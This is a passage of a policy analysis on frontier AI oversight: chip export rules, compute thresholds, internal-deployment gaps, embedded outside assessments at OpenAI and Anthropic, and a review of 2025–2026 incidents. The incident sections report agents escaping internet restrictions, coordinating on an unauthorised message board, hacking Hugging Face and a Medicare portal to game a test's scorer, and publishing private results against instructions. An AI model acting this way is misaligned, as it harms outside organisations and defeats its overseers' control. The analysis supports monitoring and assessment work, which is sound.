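Heim and colleagues wanted providers to rely as far as possible on information they already had. The November rule requires more, such as who owns a customer and who will receive a model, which billing records don't show. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects that some operators will need new contracts with their customers, and that those customers will need new terms with their own customers. A German AI company might have to tell its cloud provider which Chinese companies use its models, even if that provider sells competing models. The provider might then have to pass some of this information to a chip supplier, which must be able to show BIS that it made adequate checks.

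Most of this burden will fall on customers with no connection to a restricted country, because an operator has to check all its large customers to find the few that have one. Katten says that data centres in places like Europe can keep buying American chips for ordinary customers. But it advises them to screen owners, ask customers how they will use the chips, and reserve the right to audit them or cut them off. It also advises lenders to check export compliance before financing a data centre. Large cloud companies can spread these costs over thousands of customers, but a small operator may lose its chip supply because it can't produce the paperwork.

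The rule makes one exception for a use BIS regards as harmless. Computing power that restricted companies use only for commercial recommender systems, such as software that suggests products in an online shop, does not need a licence if the supplier files a report. A system that also generates text or images does not qualify. To apply the exception, a provider must know what the customer's software does, which it can't learn from power readings. Katten also found that the preamble contradicts the exception by saying that operators serving recommender systems will need a licence after 90 days.

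Officials decide licence applications case by case, so the effect of the rules depends heavily on their discretion. According to The Korea Times, President Trump suggested that his Commerce Secretary may have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid damaging relations with China. A future administration could be stricter or more lenient without changing the text of the rules.

### The dispute over legal authority

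American export law clearly lets BIS control shipments of chips, but it is less certain whether BIS can control the rental of chips already abroad. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS used to advise that its regulations did not cover computing services, since the provider does not send the user any goods, software or technology. BIS also supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would give it power over remote access. The House of Representatives passed the bill by an overwhelming majority in January 2026 (Li, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*, 2026), but it has not become law. Critics can reasonably ask why BIS wanted a new statute if it already had this power.

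BIS's answer depends on regulating both the chip and how it is used. Suppliers already need permission to export some goods for certain uses, and BIS treats a later change to a prohibited use as a transfer of the same goods. This argument is strongest when a supplier ships new chips to a data centre that it knows will serve a restricted company. It is weaker when an operator takes on a new customer using chips it has owned for years, because the operator is selling a service and no chips have moved.

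BIS also says that its 2023 rule on chips exported "for an entity" in a restricted country has always covered data centres where such an entity is the main remote user. It encourages companies that broke the rule under this reading to report themselves. A company that relied on the earlier advice about computing services would have good reason to object.

If a court rejected BIS's view of remote access, the licence requirement for the five added countries would probably survive, because it applies to shipments and transfers of the chips themselves. Chinese companies could then rent chips already installed abroad more freely, but suppliers would still need a licence to send new chips to most buyers in Malaysia. The Remote Access Security Act would settle much of the dispute if Congress passed it, but the November rule would still not cover chips in American data centres or Chinese-made chips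 in China.

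## Rules for training runs and releases, and outside assessors inside companies

Export controls determine who gets chips but don't require anyone to examine the models trained on them. Rules aimed at developers do, and most of the important ones date from 2025 and 2026.

| Rule | Who it reaches | Main duties | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for models with "systemic risk" | Providers of general-purpose models above 10^25 FLOP, and of others that the European Commission designates | Notify the Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents | The Commission's AI Office |
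| California's SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 FLOP, with heavier duties if their revenue exceeds $500 million | Publish a report before releasing a model; large developers also publish a safety framework and report on internal use every quarter | State officials, who receive summaries |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same developers, if they develop, deploy or operate a model in New York | Nearly the same as California's, plus registration | State officials, who receive summaries |
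| Illinois's SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Publish a safety framework and hire an auditor every year | An independent auditor |
| White House accord of September 2026 | The six companies that signed | Set up internal controls and a board committee, and accept an outside audit | An outside auditor |

The EU's duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines in August 2026. California's law took effect in January 2026. New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq, so developers are still preparing for it in December 2026.

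Some duties begin before a model is finished. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the EU threshold, and California treats a company as a frontier developer once it starts training a large enough model. But the most informative documents are due later. California requires a public report when a developer releases a new model, and the EU requires a detailed Model Report when a provider places one on the market.

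The rules differ more on outside checks than on developers' duties. The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, commits signatories to using qualified independent evaluators. Illinois requires an annual third-party compliance audit, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the research organisation GovAI. A compliance audit is narrower than a test of the model, because a developer could fully comply with an inadequate safety framework.

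Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord. The Associated Press describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI takes the accord to include independent assessments of its safety controls. No court can enforce the accord, so a company that broke it would risk only its reputation and its relations with the government.

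The statutes' penalties also differ greatly. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation, the same as California's, and $3 million for later ones. The EU can fine a provider 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, that is up to $600 million. If the company stood to gain $100 million from hiding something, a 14 per cent chance of detection would be enough to deter it, compared with the 99 per cent calculated earlier for California's penalty.

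### How well compute thresholds still work

By June 2025, Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models trained with over 10^25 FLOP, but only a few had passed 10^26. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that 103 to 306 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and that 45 to 148 would exceed 10^26.

A fixed threshold therefore selects more models every year, and checking them all takes longer. The evaluators' voluntary standard suggests 20 working days of outside testing per model. At that rate, one team would need about eight years to test 100 models. Kumar and Manning also considered a threshold that moves with the largest training run so far. Selecting every model trained with at least a tenth of that run's compute would cover about 15 a year, a number they expect to stay fairly stable.

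The growing workload matters more because thresholds no longer reliably pick out the most dangerous models. As Epoch AI's examples showed, longer reasoning, tools and distillation have weakened the link between training compute and ability. Ansari found that none of the threshold regimes he examined imposed a duty based on the compute used to run a model.

A rough calculation shows how hard it would be to add a compute threshold for running models. Running a model takes about two FLOP per parameter for each token. If a model with 100 billion parameters makes 1,000 attempts at a problem, each 10,000 tokens long, it uses about 2 × 10^18 FLOP. That is one five-millionth of the EU's training threshold, and a busy service uses that much all the time.

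In a broader criticism summarised by Ansari, the computer scientist Sara Hooker argues that the relationship between training compute and risk is not stable, and that more compute doesn't always mean more risk. A compute threshold based on past models may therefore be wrong for future ones. It also doesn't account for abilities that depend on how people use a model.

Defenders of thresholds accept much of this but say a threshold is only a first filter. Ansari cites Pistillo and colleagues, who consider thresholds practical if regulators add capability tests and monitoring after release. This is a good answer to the complaint that thresholds select harmless models, since later tests can clear them. It helps less with any dangerous models that fall below the threshold, because nobody has to test those.

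Suppose ten dangerous models exist, eight of them are above the threshold, and later tests catch 75 per cent of those eight, or six models. If more efficient methods then let developers reach the same abilities with less training, so that only five of the ten are above the threshold, equally good tests would catch fewer than four.

The laws include some protection against this. The Commission can designate a model below 10^25 FLOP if its abilities justify doing so. California counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards its total, which will matter more as reinforcement learning grows. For models already covered by the EU's Code, Kwon and Casper note that new tools or more computation per answer can require the provider to update its report. These provisions don't help much with a small model that nobody has brought to the regulator's attention.

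### Models that stay inside the company

A model far above every threshold can still avoid a release gate if its developer never releases it. Kwon and Casper examined how the EU, California and New York rules and a proposed federal law treat such models.

Kwon and Casper think the EU AI Act probably covers most AI systems that companies use internally, though the Act's boundaries remain untested. It applies to systems that a company puts into service for its "own use", and a general-purpose model counts as on the market once its provider builds it into such a system. The Act exempts systems made solely for scientific research, but Kwon and Casper argue that this exemption shouldn't cover a company that uses a model to speed up its own product development.

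Even so, they expect regulators to learn much less about an internal model than about a released one. Regulators would mainly see the provider's general description of its safety procedures, without the test results and capability descriptions in a Model Report.

California and New York define deployment as making a model available to a third party, but their laws set separate duties for internal use. Large developers must explain how they assess catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. They must also review those assessments when deciding whether to use a model "extensively" inside the company. Neither law defines "extensively", so a developer could argue that a model writing much of the company's code is still in development, and officials would have no threshold of users, tasks or hours to check that claim against.

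The quarterly reports are confidential summaries, and neither state has an independent way to verify them. New York's register will list developers but not the systems they run, and California has no register. The federal bill, introduced in September 2025, would let the Department of Energy demand code, training data and model parameters, but officials would first have to know whom to ask. Kwon and Casper call this problem circular because regulators need information about a model to establish their authority over it, and need that authority to get the information.

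Incident reports and whistleblowers can alert regulators to problems inside a company. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident and California gives them 15 days, though both states require a report within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. California also protects employees responsible for managing such risks when they report concerns, but Kwon and Casper found no equivalent in the New York law. Incident reporting and whistleblowing both depend on someone inside the company recognising a problem, so they reveal little about normal use.

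Developers also decide which changes to a model are large enough to report. Suppose a company improves an internal system's score on some task by 1 per cent every working day, but reports none of these changes because each seems too small to count as a new model. After 60 working days, roughly one quarter, the score is 82 per cent higher than when the company last reported.

### What a release gate misses

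Most outside evaluators have tested the final version of a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such tests come too late for some of the worst risks. For example, a model used only by employees could already interfere with the training of its successor. The danger also depends on how the company monitors its models and responds to warnings, which an evaluator can't see by questioning a model.

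OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks revealed failures that the company's existing pre-deployment evaluations had not detected. OpenAI suspended access and used the failures to design new evaluations. An approval requirement based on the earlier evaluations would also have missed these failures.

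Tests of the finished model may also miss behaviour that was visible earlier in training. Charnock and colleagues cite evidence that scheming, in which a model covertly pursues a goal of its own, can increase during training and then disappear from view. The model may have stopped stating its reasons openly while still behaving the same way. An evaluator would need versions saved during training to see the increase.

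### What a gate can and can't undo

A gate for a closed model can delay the release, make it conditional on better safeguards or limit access to a small group of customers. If a danger gets past the gate, the developer can still correct the mistake later by adding a classifier, closing accounts or withdrawing the model.

Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, it can't repair the copies that people already have. *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety'* (Weedon, 2025) describes how OpenAI offered $500,000 in prizes to people who found new weaknesses in two of its open-weight models. Such a contest can still improve the next model.

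The gate for an open-weight model therefore has to be much more reliable. Suppose a developer withdraws a dangerous hosted model two months after release on average, while copies of a dangerous open-weight model stay useful for two years. Each mistake with an open-weight model then lasts twelve times as long. If the gate for hosted models misses 12 per cent of the dangerous ones, the gate for open-weight models can miss only 1 per cent to keep the expected exposure the same. This assumes equal use per month and ignores the fact that users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards.

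### Seven choices in an embedded assessment

Embedded assessments put outsiders inside an AI company, with access to its staff, systems and unfinished models. They are meant to catch problems that checks before a training run or release miss. On-site inspection is routine in other industries. American slaughterhouses can't operate without a federal inspector present, and the US nuclear regulator keeps at least two resident inspectors at each power plant.

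The first such assessment of a leading AI developer took place in March 2026. One person from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks testing part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents (models that take actions to carry out tasks). METR found weaknesses that Anthropic had not known about, and Anthropic fixed one within 24 hours. METR and Redwood Research later did similar work at OpenAI, where they spent six days investigating the agents that had attacked the AI company Hugging Face.

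Charnock and colleagues drew on these cases and on inspections in other industries to identify seven questions that a developer and its assessors must settle.

| Question | Main options | What Charnock and colleagues recommend |
|---|---|---|
| What do assessors examine? | Monitoring of internal agents, limits on what agents can do, model alignment | All three, and later other areas such as security |
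| How do they gather evidence? | From systems, staff and documents | From all three, with the access of an employee doing similar work |
| How long do they stay? | For a fixed period, until they finish, or continuously | Continuously |
| When do they assess? | At the developer's choice, on a schedule, after an event, or unannounced | All the time, with extra investigations after serious incidents |
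| What terms apply? | Access rights, security, independence, legal protection | Terms agreed in advance, with no pay that depends on the findings |
| What do they publish? | Nothing, a notice, a summary or a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter |
| Who hears about serious problems? | Nobody in particular, a senior employee, the board or a government body | A named senior employee, then the board |

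The recommendation on evidence matters because each source can expose gaps in the others. For example, a document might state that a monitoring system covers all agents, a test might show that it doesn't, and an engineer might explain why. Charnock and colleagues want developers to grant requests for further information by default and explain any refusal.

Charnock and colleagues prefer continuous assessment because internal systems change so quickly. It would also prevent a developer from inviting outsiders only when it expects a good result. Where continuous access isn't possible, unannounced visits could help, as inspection games predict, but a developer may need notice to vet the visitors and prepare secure equipment. Assessors who are always present may grow too close to the people they assess, so Charnock and colleagues suggest rotating them or having colleagues outside the company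 review their findings.

Developers worry most about trade secrets and bad publicity. To protect trade secrets, the paper proposes safeguards such as company-owned devices, limits on what assessors can take away, and a waiting period before they can join a competitor. The worry about publicity is harder to remove because a useful assessment may find something embarrassing. While assessments remain voluntary, companies that accept them take on legal and reputational risks that others avoid by refusing. This is a strong argument for making assessments compulsory, although Charnock and colleagues recommend only that developers start hosting them now.

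The work also takes more time and money than a short visit suggests. In the Hugging Face investigation, the assessors had about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries to review, and they spent roughly $400,000 on AI systems to help analyse them. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, later wrote that these systems' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing important details. Even with employee-like access, a few assessors would have far more records than they could read.

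Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends a narrower task, in which assessors try to verify or disprove specific safety claims by the developer and report publicly on the result. A specific claim, such as that no model has tried to evade monitoring during internal use, lets assessors identify the records they need. This approach could miss a danger that no claim mentions, so Charnock and colleagues' case for open-ended investigation still applies. Apollo Research also warns that assessments may achieve little if the findings don't affect the developer's decisions.

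### OpenAI's four agreements

In September 2026, after the summer's incidents, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei committed his company to hosting embedded evaluators with continuing access. Sam Altman of OpenAI then promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Access |
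|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring records |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Saved versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce, a non-profit research lab | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December, with a handful of models and selected tests |
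| Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models | Models during training, to find and correct unwanted behaviour | Researchers working at OpenAI with Goodfire's own software |

Six weeks covers only about 12 per cent of a year and four months a third, whereas Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment. The choice of subjects is better, because Apollo Research and METR will both look at training, which a release gate doesn't cover. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) also includes internal deployment.

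METR will set its own priorities within the chosen training run. METR had proposed a broad survey of misalignment, and the AI newsletter thezvi quotes OpenAI's acknowledgement that this scope is narrower. OpenAI has also provisionally agreed to let METR assess its monitoring, but the two have not settled the scope of that second assessment.

The four also differ in how independent they are. Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI will cover computing costs, provide equipment and workspace, and must approve the Transluce staff who take part. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some findings. The newsletter compares this to contract work. Such work may still make models safer, but it gives outsiders less reason to trust the results.

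### Who controls the published findings

Apollo Research will publish two reports describing its methods, conclusions and limitations. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, even if that information is evidence for a conclusion, but cannot ask for a removal because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research can then explain how the removal affects its conclusions.

Apollo Research faces a stricter limit on reporting what OpenAI employees say. It can publish information from those conversations only if OpenAI formally confirms it or the assessors can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo Research can report the refusal, so readers could learn that something is missing but not what it was.

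Under the pilot described in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce controls the wording of its report but can't publish results about such models. The complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can raise concerns with the committee directly. The board could then act on a danger in an internal model, but the public might not hear about it. This recreates part of the gap that Kwon and Casper found in the law.

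These terms improve on those of an exercise that METR and Redwood Research ran at OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August. OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public a broad summary, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The assessors couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had removed. OpenAI said it had since fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the assessors had not verified the repairs. A continuous assessment would let them return and test each repair.

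### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

The new access falls well short of an employee's, as Transluce says of its own agreement. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, according to *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR report carried by Boise State Public Radio. None could read the company's internal Slack messages. She said employees help assessors find their blind spots.

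Apollo Research's assessors can speak freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Apollo Research can suggest more people for OpenAI to approve, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. But an employee who wants to report a problem without managers knowing will probably not use that process.

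Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, argues that a truly independent investigation would not give the company so much say over what assessors examine. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed also regard the agreements as a retreat from Altman's promise. One of them, Mikita Balesni, wrote that he saw outside auditors negotiate over small improvements in access, and that none of the colleagues he asked had a good answer for why this was necessary after the public commitment.

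OpenAI replies that embedded assessments have no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. It told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and seek statements about what they learn informally, according to the report on Boise State Public Radio. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said assessors would get deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

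Both sides may be right about the facts. The assessors will see material that outsiders have rarely seen, and a short first trial is a reasonable way to find practical problems. But OpenAI promised employee-like access in September, and a lack of standards doesn't explain why it excluded Slack or restricted conversations. Access may grow, since Transluce and OpenAI intend to carry out a broader assessment in early 2027, though they have not finalised the details.

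None of the four assessments is designed to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, as thezvi points out. This limits their use for enforcement. For instance, an assessor might find that a monitoring system works well without learning whether managers ignored its warnings before a release.

### Safety cases before training continues

In September 2026 OpenAI proposed requiring a safety case before frontier training continues. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms have long prepared them. The requirement would move the burden of proof to the developer while stopping training could still prevent a more dangerous model from being completed.

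The evidence would have to come from the unfinished model and its predecessors, and it would become outdated as training went on. One remedy would be to repeat the argument each time the total compute doubled. Between 10^24 and 10^26 FLOP, that would mean seven reviews, the first at 10^24 and the last at 6.4 × 10^25. No version of the model would then have more than twice the training compute of the last one reviewed. But as the o1 example showed, a little extra training can sometimes add a lot of ability, so reviewers might also need to respond to sudden gains in test scores.

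Embedded assessors could test the claims in a safety case. Apollo Research's pilot already examines four such claims, including that training did not encourage models to subvert oversight and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind any attempt to do so. Transluce will see some of OpenAI's safety case documents. Charnock and colleagues note that evaluations of a training run can proceed alongside it without delaying a release. But with a compulsory safety case, training would have to wait if the argument failed.

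Someone would have to decide whether the case for continuing the training run had failed. If the developer's managers decided, they would weigh the safety of continuing against the cost of leaving thousands of chips idle. An outside regulator would have less reason to approve a weak case, but it would need staff who could judge the evidence within days, and access to the training run to check that the evidence was complete.

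## AI incidents of 2025 and 2026 traced to the stage where they began

OpenAI's agreements with outside assessors followed a summer in which several companies' AI agents broke into other organisations' systems, mostly during tests. These incidents offer some evidence about where a check would have helped. The table compares eight of them on the same five questions. An incident "began" at the earliest stage where the behaviour or plan appeared, which can be well before it did any harm. Time to discovery runs from the first break-in until the company running the model or the test recognised what had happened.

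| Incident | Where it began | Who noticed | Time to discovery | Who had the information | Could a check there have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage using Claude, reported November 2025 | Use after release | Anthropic | Start date not published | Developer, from monitoring use | Partly: it ended the campaign after some break-ins |
| Copying of Claude's abilities through false accounts, reported February 2026 | Use after release | Anthropic | Not published | Developer, from monitoring accounts | Partly: one campaign was still running |
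| Breaches of three organisations in Anthropic's tests, from April 2026 | Testing | Anthropic, in a later review | Three to four months for the earliest | Developer, from test records | Probably, with live monitoring |
| Australian Medicare portal, 18 June 2026 | Internal evaluation | OpenAI, in a later review | Up to 55 days | Developer, from evaluation records | Probably, with live monitoring |
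| Hugging Face, 11–13 July 2026 | Training | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Nine days | Developer, from training and evaluation records | Yes: OpenAI had earlier warnings |
| Model that published private test results, disclosed July 2026 | Internal use | OpenAI | Not published | Developer, from records of internal use | Possibly |
| Test at the UK's AISI, 2026 | Testing by an outsider | AISI | Contained within an hour | Tester, from network monitoring | Partly: it limited the incident |
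| OpenAI training run, 20 September 2026 | Training | OpenAI | Five days at most | Developer, from training records | Partly: OpenAI stopped the run after the agent had reached the internet |

Six of the eight incidents began before release, and in all six the developer or tester had records of what the agents were doing. Nobody discovered any of the eight at a release gate or through a compute provider's customer checks.

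### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its agents could find and exploit weaknesses in software. For the test, it had switched off some of the safeguards its public products use, because they would have hidden the models' full ability. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access. Many of the 898 tasks may have been impossible, since there are 198 that no model has ever solved.

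METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents communicated on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private code repositories.

Hugging Face believed that the agents were trying to steal the test's answers. METR, which read transcripts of their reasoning, concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the scoring software worked. In either case, the agents were trying to cheat on a test, and the attack had nothing to do with Hugging Face's business.

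Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. On 19 July an alert led OpenAI to investigate unusual activity on its own systems. On 20 July, a week after the attack had ended, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials, learned that Hugging Face had already done so, and discovered that it was itself responsible (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

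### Warnings from training onwards

The behaviour had appeared in training more than two months earlier. On 8 May, an agent in a training run tried to get around its internet restrictions because its task depended on files it couldn't open, but it failed. On 12 May, another agent left a message asking others for a missing file, and by 26 May agents had reached the internet.

OpenAI then had at least three chances to act. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed instances of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to the hacking evaluation, but on-call staff advised that the evaluation didn't need to stop. On 5 July, responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of an internal system. OpenAI took the system offline, made repairs and restarted its hacking evaluations two days later.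 Agents reached the internet again on 8 July.

These warnings came 46, 14 and 6 days before the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI's monitoring had detected the problem but the company's response failed, so a more sensitive detector alone might not have prevented the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs, and OpenAI accepts that some could have triggered an earlier response. In early July, the leaders responsible for incidents did not know about the message board or understand its significance.

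An outside assessor might have judged the same records differently because they had no evaluation to finish. But the assessor would also have needed the power to stop the work, or a quick way to reach someone who had it.

OpenAI later reviewed its training records. In one run that contributed to the main model behind the attack, agents increasingly probed the systems around them, and serious cases of unauthorised communication rose sharply. Training sometimes reinforced such behaviour, because agents could earn a reward for the right result even when they got it by forbidden means. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI* report, OpenAI concluded that the breach was as much a failure of alignment as of security.

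This is the best evidence that the incident began in training, but it comes from OpenAI alone. METR's investigation focused on 7 to 13 July and did not cover the earlier incidents in training. METR has since called for independent investigations into whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, a full investigation could take weeks or months.

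OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but OpenAI expanded the monitoring after studying this incident, so the claim is weak evidence that the monitoring would catch a different one.

The response would also have had to be fast. The agents went from running commands on one Hugging Face machine to having administrator access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and expects them to pause the activity if they can't rule out a real problem within another 30. Responding within an hour would have been fast enough in July, but a quarterly visit from outside assessors would have been too slow. Assessors who studied the training runs in late May, however, would have had more than six weeks to raise the alarm.

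By August, OpenAI had extended this monitoring to reinforcement learning. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got past its internet restrictions and queried an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped the run and had disclosed the incident by 25 September, so it discovered the incident within five days. That was faster than in July, but too late to keep the agent off the internet.

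### Could a test of the finished model have caught it?

Apollo Research claims that testing final models could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because it arose much earlier in development. This is correct for the model that did most of the attacking. OpenAI had built that model for internal research and never intended to release it, so it would not have reached a pre-release check.

The test would have come late even for a model that OpenAI did plan to release. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) quotes Apollo Research's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, as writing that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm."

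The other model in the attack, GPT-5.6 Sol, is a harder test of the claim because OpenAI also sells it. After the incident, OpenAI wrote an evaluation to measure how often a model breaks into surrounding systems during the hacking test, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model had the public product's instructions and software.

Suppose the behaviour appears in 3 per cent of runs without them and 0.03 per cent with them (both figures are invented). The chance of seeing it at least once in a hundred runs would then be 95 per cent in the first case and 3 per cent in the second. A release test under realistic conditions could therefore pass a model that is dangerous inside the company. METR also found that agents reached some milestones together that they could not have reached alone, so testing one agent at a time might have missed the problem.

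Tests of a finished model can still reveal such behaviour, as the July evaluation did, though it harmed Hugging Face. OpenAI's new evaluation suggests that testers can measure the tendency once they know what to look for, if they have a secure place to test. A regulator could use the result to decide whether to allow a release, but it would come too late to prevent any harm done during training.

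Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) made a broader argument for earlier checks shortly before the attack. It proposes that outsiders test model versions saved during training, inspect the training data and transcripts, and review how the developer responded to warnings. Its main concern is scheming that is visible partway through training but hidden by the end. Apollo Research is very uncertain how often this happens, but thinks scheming is likely easier to detect during training.

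The Hugging Face case doesn't settle that question, because the agents mostly stated their plans openly in their written reasoning. They tried to deceive the automated scorer, but OpenAI found little evidence that they tried to deceive human reviewers. The case supports inspecting training because the harm came early, not because the finished model had learned to hide. Apollo Research has an interest in the outcome, since it carries out assessments of this kind.

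### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. According to an OpenAI email quoted in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, the agent read parts of internal program files, obtained a list of files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact relatively minor, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

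Accounts differ slightly on the stage where the break-in began. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that OpenAI's research team had used an internal model to research public spending on medicine, which sounds like internal deployment. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that OpenAI called the work an "internal evaluation" and found the break-in during a review of evaluation and training runs. By OpenAI's account, then, the break-in began in internal testing. On either account, a release gate would not have prevented it, because the model was internal and lacked the usual safeguards.

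| Date in 2026 | Event | Days after the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June (19 June in Australia) | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident | 55 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | 84 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff see the email | 85 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of it | 93 |
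| 24 September | The government announces it in Australia | 98 |

OpenAI took up to 55 days to find the break-in and then at least 29 more to report it. The agency checked the inbox only once a day, which added about 36 hours to the delay. Australia is also investigating why its own systems failed to detect the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

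OpenAI's review was a response to the Hugging Face attack, and without that attack the Medicare break-in might have stayed unnoticed in the company's records. A reporting deadline would have helped only after OpenAI had checked those records. If California's 15-day limit had applied from 12 August, OpenAI would have had to report by 27 August, two weeks earlier than it did. But such a minor breach probably wouldn't meet California's narrow definition of a critical safety incident.

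### Breaches in other tests

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic also reviewed its records of 141,006 runs and found that its models had broken into three outside organisations, according to thezvi's *Further Developments About Internal AI Models Hacking Things*. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the tests were misconfigured and dated back to April. Meta later made a disclosure too, according to *evaluations never sealed* on the personal blog onyxdigital.

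If each organisation's breach took place in a single run, about one run in 47,000 contained a breach. An evaluator who did 100 similar runs would have had about a 0.2 per cent chance of seeing one. For a 95 per cent chance, the evaluator would have needed about 141,000 runs, as many as Anthropic reviewed. No outside evaluator could do that many in the few days before a release. The developer already had the records and needed only to search them, ideally while the tests were running.

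The UK's AISI discovered its own incident much sooner. Onyxdigital reports that AISI's security monitoring flagged unusual traffic during an evaluation and that staff contained the incident within an hour. AISI acknowledged that the alarm came from general network monitoring. Monitoring designed for the evaluation could have flagged or blocked the behaviour earlier. OpenAI has said that two outside testing partners identified incidents in which its models went beyond the intended limits of a test, and AISI's case may be one of them.

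The victims were less reliable at detecting break-ins. Two of the three organisations that Anthropic's models breached had not noticed, according to onyxdigital, and neither had Services Australia. Including Hugging Face, at most two of the five victims detected the break-in themselves, so overseers who waited for victims to complain would have missed most of these cases.

Some incidents before release began outside tests. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* describes another unreleased OpenAI model, which ignored an instruction to keep its test results private and published them online. OpenAI withdrew the model from internal use because of this and other incidents.

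### Espionage and false accounts

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to try to spy on about 30 organisations around the world, and had succeeded in a small number of cases. Anthropic estimated that Claude had done 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with people stepping in for a few important decisions.

Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September. Over the next ten days it closed accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It did not say when the campaign began, so outsiders cannot calculate how long detection took. Some security researchers complained that its report lacked the technical details other defenders would need to check its claims or look for the same attackers.

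Monitoring use was the right form of oversight in this case because the danger came from the group's purpose, which no test before release could have revealed. Once the group was sending requests, Anthropic could examine them together and close the accounts.

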